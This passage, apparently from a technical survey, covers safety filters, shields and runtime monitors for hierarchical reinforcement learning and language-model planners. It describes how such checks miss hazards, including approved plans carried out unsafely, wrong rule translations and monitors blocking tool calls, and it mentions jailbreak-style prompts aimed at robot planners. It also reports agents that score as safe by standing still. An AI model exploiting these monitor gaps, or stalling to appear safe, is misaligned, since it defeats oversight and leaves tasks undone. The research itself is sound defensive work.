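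where d₀ is a fixed margin, v the approach speed and a the available deceleration. The last term is the braking distance. It deals with the earlier example of a robot that reaches a subgoal 1 metre from a wall too fast to stop. If the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, then, ignoring the radius and the fixed margin, the guard lets it be there only at a speed of at most √2, or about 1.4, metres per second.

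Guo and colleagues report that policies trained with 3 agents and 3 obstacles kept almost perfect safety rates with up to 21 agents or obstacles. Since the guard uses the same formula for each nearby object, it needs no retraining when the number of objects changes. The formal guarantee again depends on assumptions about the agents' motion.

### A one-step shield for a power grid

A guard can use a simulator instead of equations that describe a safe margin. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) applies this to a simulated electricity network. The manager proposes either to do nothing or to disconnect one transmission line. A shield simulates the proposal one step ahead and blocks it if any line would carry more than 98% of its limit.

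Malik tested the system on a small grid in which a line failed at the start of each episode. Over 20 episodes of up to 200 steps, the averages were:

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line load | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 50 | 121% | – |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Manager with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped the single policy survive about three times as long, but lines still exceeded their limits by 14%. One likely reason is that the shield falls back on doing nothing, which may cause an overload after a line has failed. Malik also says the shield is limited by looking only one step ahead, because an overload can take several steps to spread. The manager seems to have kept the grid away from such situations, since the shield intervened only once in every four episodes.

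On a larger grid, the advantage disappeared. All four controllers survived for 200 steps. The load peaked at 88% with the single policy without a shield and 87% with the manager with a shield. The manager without a shield did worst, with a peak of 98%.

These results deserve less weight than the others in this section. Each of the manager's commands lasts a single step, so it is unclear what the hierarchy adds. The paper also gives two different rules for replacing a blocked action, and it still contains a drafting note about its figures.

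### What only one level can prevent

The two levels have different information and different ways to respond:

| | Check on commands | Guard on the worker |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | At decision points | At every step |
| What it uses | A prediction of the whole route, and the other agents' commands if one manager directs them all | The worker's actual state and nearby obstacles |
| What it can change | Where the worker goes | The next action |
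| What it misses | Anything that departs from the prediction | Traps beyond its look-ahead or its sensors |

Suppose two fixed-wing drones enter a canyon from opposite ends. The canyon is too narrow for them to turn or pass each other, they can't fly slower than 15 metres per second, and their sensors have a range of 90 metres. They detect each other 3 seconds before they collide, and by then neither has an action that avoids the collision. A guard on each drone would have allowed every step up to that point. A manager that has access to both routes can prevent the collision by holding one drone back until the other has left.

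The drone from the first section has a controller that acts every 0.03 seconds and a manager that chooses a command every 1.5 seconds. If it is flying at 5 metres per second and a bird crosses its path 0.3 seconds after the manager's last decision, the drone will travel another 6 metres before the manager can respond, whereas a guard on the controller can respond within 15 centimetres. A check on commands could prevent this collision only by allowing for every bird that might appear, and it would reject almost every flight.

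The outcome of the canyon example depends on what information the guards have. If the drones shared their positions and each guard predicted far enough ahead, the guards could stop the second drone from entering. A guard with access to K, the set of states from which the system can always continue safely, can avoid dead ends without help from the manager. But with many interacting agents, K is usually too large to calculate.

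*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Aloor, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses conflicts between safety constraints in groups of robots. Reachability and barrier functions can give rigorous guarantees for a few interacting robots, but in larger groups the constraints can conflict. A robot may then have no action that satisfies all of them, or the whole group may come to a standstill.

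Aloor and colleagues keep a safety filter at the bottom level, below the learned policy. Reachability analysis conservatively estimates the region where the filter's constraints can't conflict, and the policy learns to spend as little time as possible outside it. The design discourages robots from leaving this region rather than forbidding it, because a ban would make them needlessly cautious. A robot that leaves may therefore reach a state where its filter has no safe action available.

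## When the worker changes, the model is wrong or no command is allowed

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that the worker stays the same, that the model of the environment is right, that the filter observes the whole state and that each command runs to its end. Any of these assumptions can be false. Even if they all hold, a filter is useless if it forbids every command that would complete the task.

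### A worker that keeps learning

In many hierarchical systems the manager and the worker train together, so the worker's behavior may change after a check is made. On the small grid, a worker that moves vertically first can safely receive 11 goals from the start cell. If it switched to moving horizontally first, only five of those goals would stay safe. Both orders earn the same reward, so even a small update could cause the switch.

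A filter that learns only from results would detect a change in the worker through accidents. Suppose a goal has a safety score of 1, and each accident moves the score a tenth of the way towards 0. The score would fall below 0.5 only after the seventh accident.

None of the studies discussed so far measured how quickly approvals go out of date during joint training. The tests of POS used fixed routines as options, and Ascari and colleagues leave the safe learning of options to future work.

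### Keeping approvals valid

The simplest remedy is to train the worker, freeze it, check it and only then train the manager. But a frozen worker can't improve at the commands the manager turns out to use most. A designer can alternate between training the two levels, but must repeat the check after each round of worker training.

Krasowski (2024) notes in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that every policy update requires a new verification. Verifying a driving policy for every possible traffic situation is infeasible even once. An online check takes less computation because it covers only the current situation, but it still needs an up-to-date description of the worker. For example, RTS checks plans online, but its error sets come from simulations of one tracking controller, so a new controller would need new simulations. The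 worker's policy must also stay the same until the approved command ends.

A third remedy is to check commands against a limit on behaviour that every permitted worker must respect. If the worker on the grid is only required to take some shortest route, the check approves five goals, the same five that still pass after the worker's habit changes. The manager loses six goals, but the worker can keep training as long as something enforces the limit.

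Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, prove a bound that could serve as such a limit. Let h be a robot's distance from an obstacle minus a safety margin ρ, so that a collision requires h < −ρ. A barrier condition lets h shrink at a rate of at most αh. If the robot starts with h ≥ 0 and never exceeds the permitted rate by more than ν, then

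h ≥ −ν/α at every step, however long it runs.

With α = 2 per second and ρ = 0.1 metres, the robot can't collide as long as it exceeds the permitted approach speed by less than 0.2 metres per second. The bound applies to any policy that meets this condition, however it was trained. It assumes the robot sets its speed directly. If the robot controls only its acceleration, an extra error term can use up most of the margin.

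Someone still has to show that each new version of the worker meets the condition. Gadipudi and colleagues do this through the training loss, which limits the average violation over the states used in training. That average bounds the probability of a collision only if the training states cover the states the robot visits later.

### Planning for a set of possible models

A shield built from recorded runs treats its risk estimates as exact. Suppose a command has failed in 2 of 100 runs and the designer accepts a risk of up to 5%. The shield allows the command because the estimated risk is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the true risk could be above the limit. With 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would be about 1.2% to 3.1%, entirely below the limit.

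Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields that use the whole interval. For each state s and action a, the shield has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition probabilities. It also keeps a violation budget y, the largest probability of breaking the rule that it will still accept from the current state onwards. Before acting, the agent assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield allows the action if

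max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y,

where each v(s′) must be at least β(s′), an upper limit on the risk that remains in s′ if the agent behaves as safely as possible and the transition probabilities are the worst in the set. If the agent chooses at random between actions, the condition applies to the average.

For example, suppose the risk budget is 5%, and an action leads to a hallway, from which the agent can continue without risk, or to a ledge, where even the safest behaviour has a 20% risk. If the probability of reaching the ledge is between 5% and 20%, the lowest achievable total risk in the worst case is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the shield allows the action. The agent could assign the ledge a budget of up to 25%, but at 25% it would have to avoid all risk in the hallway.

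Dividing the budget also helps in Heck and colleagues' two-corridor example. With a limit of 50%, the agent can assign all the permitted risk to the left corridor, and the shield then allows the shortcut only there.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the starting budget is p, the probability of a violation is at most p under every model in the set, and that the agent always has at least one permitted choice. They also prove that, under some conditions and with an exact β, the best policy the shield allows gets as much reward as the best policy that is safe under every model in the set. When the sets come from samples, the safety guarantee holds with the probability that they contain the true model, which was 95% in the experiments.

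Sampling alone can't show that an accident is impossible. After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still extends to about 3.6%. The designer therefore has to know in advance which transitions can occur, or assume that any possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

The experiments used two versions each of a video-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. A shield based on single estimates often gave high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the threshold but gave lower rewards, which approached those of a shield with the true model as the number of samples grew. In the version of Pacman with slippery movement, the sets from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the threshold.

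In ordinary Pacman, the ghost was allowed to catch the player in at most 5% of episodes. Each evaluation used 15 episodes. At a 5% rate, the ghost would catch the player less than once per evaluation on average, so a single evaluation is a weak test of that limit.

These shields check single actions, and the study did not test options. A version for options would need a set of possible outcomes for each command, including violations that happen while the worker carries it out. The theorem allows the transition probabilities to change at every step as long as they stay within the set, so such a shield could also cover a worker that keeps learning. But intervals estimated from one worker's runs may not contain the probabilities for a later worker, so the designer would have to widen them or collect new samples.

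### Hazards the filter can't observe

Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey that a filter can check a choice only if it observes the state to within known error limits. When part of the state is hidden, a cautious filter can approve only commands that are safe in every state that fits the observations.

Suppose exactly one of the three cells in column 3 contains the hazard, and the robot can sense only neighbouring cells. From the start, every command that crosses column 3 fails the check. The command (2,1) passes, and from there the robot can sense (3,1). If that cell is clear, the robot can cross along the bottom row. If it contains the hazard, the other two rows are clear. The manager therefore has to use short commands that end where the robot can gather more information, which loses some of the benefit of long commands.

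Gadipudi and colleagues compared robots that observed a whole 10-metre arena with robots that sensed only what was within 2.5 or 3 metres. With three robots, four obstacles and no filter, the robots with the full view collided in 7–8% of episodes. The robots with limited sensing never collided, because they waited at narrow gaps that the others cut through. However, they reached about 94% of their goals, compared with 99% for the robots with the full view. The two groups also used different neural networks, so the comparison does not show that a limited view is itself safer.

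There is little evidence on how command filters perform when hazards are hidden. The tests of POS used noise-free sensors, and robust shields assume that all safety-relevant parts of the state are visible.

### Stopping a command halfway

An approved command may be safe only if the worker finishes it. In the earlier example with nine options, the worker can wait only at the goal. If the manager interrupts the trip along the top row at (3,3), the worker can start another safe option there. If the manager interrupts the trip at (2,3), the cell itself is safe, but no option is available and the worker can't wait.

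A manager can interrupt safely by switching only if the new command passes the check from the worker's current state, and otherwise letting the old command continue. The original check covered the rest of the old command's route, so continuing is safe as long as that check's assumptions still hold.

A timer, a hardware fault or a person with a stop button can end a command regardless of this rule. If that can happen at any moment, every state along the route, not just the last, must belong to K, the set of states with a safe way to continue.

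The lane-change filter avoids the problem by not letting the manager abandon a lane change. Krasowski and colleagues treat the manoeuvre as finished only when the car points within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the lane's direction and its centre is within a quarter of a lane's width of the centre line. Their study therefore provides no evidence on whether stopping between lanes is safe. If another driver broke the law halfway through, the original check would no longer apply, and the car would need a safe way out of the unfinished manoeuvre.

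### When no command passes

A deadlock occurs when the filter rejects every command. The rejections may be correct because the system has already left K, or the filter may be unable to prove that a safe command is safe.

Projection can lead towards a deadlock. Krasowski and colleagues found in their benchmark that moving an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set often leaves a much smaller safe set at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost no safe actions. Small rounding errors can also make the search for the nearest safe action fail.

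Gadipudi and colleagues' filter always returns an action, but that action sometimes violates the filter's own safety condition. A robot coasting towards an obstacle may have no acceleration that satisfies every constraint, so for such robots the filter allows a violation but is designed to keep it small.

A fallback has to work from the state where the deadlock occurs and stay safe for as long as the deadlock lasts. The cruise controller in the lane-change study is proven safe for an unlimited time. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a weaker arrangement, in which the filter searches for a certified action for a fixed number of steps and then hands control to a learned fallback policy. The search and the fallback both rely on a learned estimate of safety, so an error in training could affect them together.

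A fallback can also keep the system safe without ending the deadlock. For example, a robot may stop in front of an obstacle while the manager keeps proposing the same command.

### Safe because it stands still

A filter can allow some commands and still forbid all the useful ones. If the designer knows nothing about which way the worker moves on the small grid, three goals pass the every-route check at the start, but no sequence of approved commands leads to (5,2). To cross column 3, the worker must leave (3,1) or (3,3), and from either cell an unpredictable move may enter the hazard, so the system can satisfy the safety proof only by staying on the left forever.

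An agent that stands still can look excellent if only violations are counted. The safety rules in the POS tests define stopping as safe, so an agent that never moved would have a perfect record. In the ITES study, several baselines kept their costs low mainly by standing still.

Gadipudi and colleagues report a similar failure in CBF-RL, an earlier method that trains robots behind a filter and penalizes them for approaching a barrier. With three robots and four obstacles, robots that set their speed directly reached at most 0.2% of their goals. In a crowded space, every path passes close to something, so the penalty discourages every route. The robots did little better with the filter, and without it they still collided in 5–21% of episodes.

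Long tasks with rare rewards make excessive caution more likely, because the agent has few successes to learn from. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023) found that methods enforcing a cost limit throughout training do poorly on such tasks. They proposed a hierarchical method that gives the lower levels extra rewards, and it outperformed the earlier methods on many benchmarks.

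In principle, a filter need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. The paper proves that an optimal policy trained and used with this filter gets as much reward as the best safe policy. In tests on a standard benchmark, the filtered agents had no safety violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered ones.

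Applied to options, the theorem would guarantee only the best result achievable with the available options. It also assumes that the environment and the filter never change. To the manager, the worker is part of the environment, so training the two together breaks this assumption. Most practical filters also reject some commands that a perfect filter would allow.

### What the manager learns from a blocked command

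PPO, the training algorithm in the lane-change study, compares how likely the new and old policies are to make a choice:

r = π_new(o | s) / π_old(o | s).

Krasowski and colleagues argue that masking leaves PPO's objective and its gradient unchanged. The manager selects only safe options, so the mask doesn't alter the ratio for the selected option, and the other part of the objective concerns the values of states, not actions.

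This is right about the form of the objective, but both probabilities have to come from the masked policy. Suppose the old policy gives a blocked option a probability of 0.5 and two safe options 0.3 and 0.2. The new policy gives the same three options 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. For the first safe option, the ratio of the raw probabilities is 1.6. After masking and rescaling, both policies choose it with probability 0.6, so the true ratio is 1. An implementation that used the raw probabilities would calculate a change even though the policy's behaviour had stayed the same.

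Replacing unsafe choices can also leave the manager with no reward signal that favours smaller errors. Suppose subgoals up to 4 metres away are safe, and the filter moves any more distant proposal back to 4 metres. Proposals of 4.1 and 9 metres then lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing.

The designer can record such an event in several ways:

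- Record the proposal with the reward that followed, as RTS does. The manager then can't distinguish 4.1 metres from 9.
- Record the proposal and subtract a penalty. With a penalty of 1 point per metre of correction, the proposals lose 0.1 and 5 points.
- Record the executed subgoal of 4 metres. The reward then belongs to the right choice, but the manager learns nothing about the proposal.
- Record both the penalized proposal and the executed subgoal.

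*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the value estimate on the executed action, because the estimate would otherwise credit actions that were never taken. Krasowski and colleagues compared all four methods on a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action helped when the filter used projection but hurt when it substituted a random safe action. PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, which may rarely choose the substituted action.

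These results concern single actions in a simple stabilization task, and there is no comparable test for commands. The manager would also need to record how long the replacement command lasts, because a command's duration affects how much its later rewards count.

### Taking the filter away

A manager trained only with a filter may depend on it. Krasowski and colleagues tested this by switching off the lane-change filter after training. The agents then caused collisions in 23% and 27% of test scenarios, compared with about 1% for agents trained without a filter. The agents trained with the filter also reached their goals less often. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contained neither dangerous situations nor the penalties for them.

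Gadipudi and colleagues found a more extreme case with teams of robots that control their own acceleration. They trained one group with soft actor-critic (SAC), which estimates the value of any action the policy might propose. Because of aliasing, SAC can overvalue unsafe proposals that the filter has always corrected. A second algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), learns only from executed actions.

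They also developed a remedy. During training, a program generates artificial states in which robots are close to a collision, and the policy learns to imitate the filter's response to them. No robot has to enter these states. With the filter removed, the average results over three seeds were:

| Training behind the filter | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
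|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC with imitation | 0% | 95.4% | 13% |
| IQL with imitation | 0% | 93.4% | 7% |
| Imitation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2% |

Learning from executed actions removed most of the collisions in the familiar setting, but the policies needed the artificial states to handle larger teams. Policies trained with the full method also flew three to five small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

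Dependence on a filter doesn't always grow during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a drifting car whose planner chooses how sharply the path should curve. The filter corrected the planner heavily at first and much less later. This drop is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the planner would be safe without the filter.

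Adding a filter only after training can also work. Krasowski and colleagues added one to agents that had trained without it. These agents caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenarios, as often as the better of the two agents trained with the filter. Training with the filter took a third as many steps as training without it, but each step took about 49 times as long, so training took about 16 times as long overall.

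*FAITH* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a learned filter. When the policy did not train through the filter, it earned less reward because it had not adapted to the corrections. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions and filled the filter's training data with them.

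## Language models as managers

Most of the managers described so far learn by reinforcement learning and either choose from a list of options or output coordinates. A large language model can do the same job with little or no training on the task. When asked to send a robot to the toilet, it writes steps in words, such as "walk to bathroom". The worker, which is navigation and grasping software, turns each step into movement. In a software agent, which might change flight bookings or edit files, the worker is often another language model that carries out the plan by calling programs, known as tools.

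Several research groups have put a formal check between the two levels. They write the safety rules in temporal logic, convert them into an automaton and test the language model's proposals against it.

### From plain-language rules to an automaton

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, describe a module that engineers can add to an existing robot planner. It works in five steps:

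1. A person writes a rule in English. A language model finds the phrases that refer to things, matches them to a fixed vocabulary and translates the sentence into temporal logic.
2. An expert checks the formula, which is easier than writing one.
3. The module joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into one automaton.
4. The planner proposes a step. The module works out how the step would change the state and advances the automaton. It blocks the step if the automaton could then no longer reach an accepting state, in which the run so far satisfies all the rules.
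5. After a block, the planner receives an explanation of which rule the step would break, and proposes another.

For example, a robot in the kitchen must enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. The planner first proposes the bathroom, which the module blocks, and then the living room, which it also blocks. After the second explanation, the planner produces a valid plan: bedroom, living room, bathroom, toilet.

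The module can also enforce some "eventually" rules, because a household task has an end. One rule requires the robot to put the mail on the office table at some point after it puts a book on the bookshelf. When the planner tried to end the task right after the robot shelved the book, the module blocked it until the robot had put the mail on the table.

Yang and colleagues tested the module on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated household, with one to five rules per task and GPT-4 as the planner. One set of rules covered the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered objects:

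| Planner | Room rules: safe runs | Room rules: task success | Object rules: safe runs | Object rules: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Module, unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Module, expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, the module again kept every run safe, with 98% task success. When the rules were only in the prompt, 34% of runs were safe, and no run with more than five rules was safe.

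Yang and colleagues assume that the module has accurate information about the state and what each action will do. In the robot test, they also assume no mechanical failures. The 100% figures therefore show that the automaton caught every forbidden step, but they don't measure whether the robot carried out the permitted ones safely.

### Writing rules for the robot's surroundings

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a whole plan at once. The designer supplies only general rules, such as not to harm anyone. A second language model, which never receives the user's request, combines these rules with the robot's current map and writes formulas specific to that place. In one test, the map was empty at first, so there were no formulas. Once the robot found a person, the model added a formula that stopped the robot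 from driving into them.

A program then converts the plan into a sequence of statements such as goto(region_1) and runs the sequence through the automaton. If it ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the safety formulas.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. In simulations with prompts designed to produce harmful plans, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. To produce the right ones, the second model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer could be a weapon. When this model produced the formulas without first reasoning in writing, the failure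 rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The theorem covers the plan's statements, which name actions and destinations. A robot on its way from region 1 to region 3 might drive through region 2 even though goto(region_2) never appears in the plan.

### What differs from a learned manager

A filter can test every option on a list of eight, but a language model can propose far more commands than that. The VirtualHome environments contain 105 objects on average, so the pattern "put X in Y" alone gives 105 × 104 = 10,920 commands, most of them absurd. A post-posed shield avoids listing them all by checking each proposal after the model makes it. The system still has to match the model's words to available actions, though, and it can match them wrongly.

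The commands are also vague. "Put the cup on the table" doesn't specify the spot, the speed or the route, whereas a subgoal in coordinates at least specifies where the worker should end up.

The safety rules themselves can be wrong, because they too start as words. In an example from Yang and colleagues, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes

¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer).

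The formula has a freezer where the English rule has a fridge. Its "until" operator, U, also requires the salmon to go in eventually, so a robot that touches neither food obeys the English rule but breaks the formula. For similar rules in the robot test, the researchers used a weaker "until" without this requirement.

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors by testing whether a model's formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. On household rules, GPT-5.5 was right 71.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 76.4%, and neither made grammatical errors. If errors are independent, a model with the higher rate has about a 26% chance (0.764⁵) of translating five rules correctly. Some wrong formulas are merely too strict, so not every error is dangerous.

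When a language model translates a task description into a formal planning language, valid syntax is weak evidence that the meaning is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such translations. GPT-4o, an older model, produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

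An automaton strictly enforces the formula it is given, even if the formula is wrong. In the VirtualHome tests, skipping the expert's check reduced both safety and task success. Another method, SELP, samples several translations of a rule and takes a vote among them, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Voting can remove occasional errors, but it won't help if the model misreads a rule the same way every time.

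### A safe plan carried out unsafely

Suppose a user asks a robot to move a lit candle from a shelf to a table. Some paper lies on a desk between them. The rule is to keep lit candles at least half a metre from paper:

G ¬(lit(candle) ∧ near(candle, paper)).

The manager proposes three steps, and the check looks up the candle's position at the end of each:

| Step | Distance from the paper when the step ends |
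|---|---|
| Pick up the candle | 3 metres |
| Walk to the table | 2 metres |
| Put the candle on the table | 2 metres |

All three states satisfy the rule, so the plan passes. The navigation software then takes the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the desk, and the candle comes within 20 centimetres of the paper. The robot has followed the command "walk to the table" but broken the rule during the second step. The command passes an endpoint check and, if there is a clear way around the desk, a some-route check, but it fails an every-route check.

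A better plan is to put the candle out, carry it to the table and relight it there. Every route then satisfies the rule, because the candle is unlit while the robot walks. A language model might well find this plan once told about the problem, but the check has to predict the problem first.

Zhan and colleagues found violations of this kind in simulation, including a lit candle too close to paper and a phone that could get wet. They evaluated plans in VirtualHome and full executions in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more detailed physics:

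| Model | Safe plans | Safe executions | Executions both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the safest plans of the models tested, but only about a third of its executions were safe. The tasks differed between the two simulators, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of execution alone, though Zhan and colleagues attribute many of the violations to the lower level. Coordinates from the language model could send a controller along an unsafe path, and the controllers usually couldn't stop for safety partway through a movement.

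To evaluate executions, they ran each task five times, merged the runs into a tree and required the rules to hold on every branch. This check covers only the routes that occurred in those runs, but it still did much better than a language model judge, which missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs.

Some robot systems also check the movement. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), the plan consists of control inputs. Much as in RTS, a safety layer checks every position the robot could reach and adjusts an unsafe plan, with the previous safe plan as the fallback. Control inputs leave the worker almost no freedom, so the check can cover the whole route if disturbances stay within known bounds. *EvoPlan* (2026) instead applies rules to measurements from a moving robot, using a version of temporal logic designed for continuous signals.

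### Checking plans compared with checking actions

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines checks on whole plans with checks on each action for software agents, and measures what each kind contributes. Checking a whole plan makes it possible to reject it before anything irreversible happens, but the plan must be complete. If the plan changes along the way, checks on each action can follow it, though they can't cover steps that the model hasn't yet written.

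In one example, an airline allows an agent to cancel a booking only after confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. The planner writes its plan as a graph with branches, and a program verifier checks every path. The verifier rejects a plan that looks up the booking, confirms that it is less than 24 hours old and then cancels it, because the plan doesn't check for flights already flown. The planner gets up to eight attempts to repair a plan. A language model then carries out the plan. The model can still call any tool at any time, so a monitor tests each call against the same rules and blocks violations.

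He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks. Success here means completing the task without a violation:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without checks | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plan check | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Plan check with ready-made sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
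| The same with an action check | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Checking plans removed only three violations for each model. This is partly because the system proceeds with its best attempt, still unverified, when the retries run out. But in a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed once the planner could use ready-made sub-plans, so most of the 12 violations remaining in that version probably came from a worker that departed from a verified plan.

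The monitor blocks any call that would break the rules used to count violations, so the zeros in the last row are not very surprising. The rise in success is more informative because it means that blocked agents often found a permitted way to finish. The rules took He and colleagues a few hours of work per benchmark, and they corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

The experiment didn't test the monitor without plan checks, so it doesn't show how much plan checks add when every action is already checked. Two earlier monitors, tested on the same tasks without verified plans, allowed 5 to 23 violations and had success rates of 26–50%, but they express rules differently.

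Other evidence suggests that blocking actions is not enough to get tasks done. Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested action checks on airline and retail tasks with two fairly small models. The checks blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, they recovered at most 21% of the time. Larger models may recover more often, and how the system responds to a violation also matters. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks the call but also tells the agent which call it has to make first, or suggests corrected inputs.

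Plan checks have a clearer advantage when one action requires another later. For example, one rule in the tests by He and colleagues requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block the agent from finishing until it has done so, but a plan check can confirm in advance that every path includes the reading step.

For a software agent, a tool call is usually the smallest step a monitor can observe, so checking every call covers every recorded step. An approved call can still do something other than what was intended, which *Look Before You Leap* (2026) terms a "silent failure". The monitor in *SOTERIA* compares each result with the tool's expected output and aborts if they don't match, but by then the call has already taken effect.

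For a robot, "walk to the table" may count as a single action in the plan but take many small movements, so a check on that action is still a check on a command, not on the movements. No study seems to compare formal checks on plans with formal checks on actions for the same robot. The closest is *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models as judges instead of formal rules. Judging a plan step by step helped weaker models find more of the harmful plans but made stronger models raise more false alarms. *PROTEA* judged only the written plans, not the robot's movements between steps.
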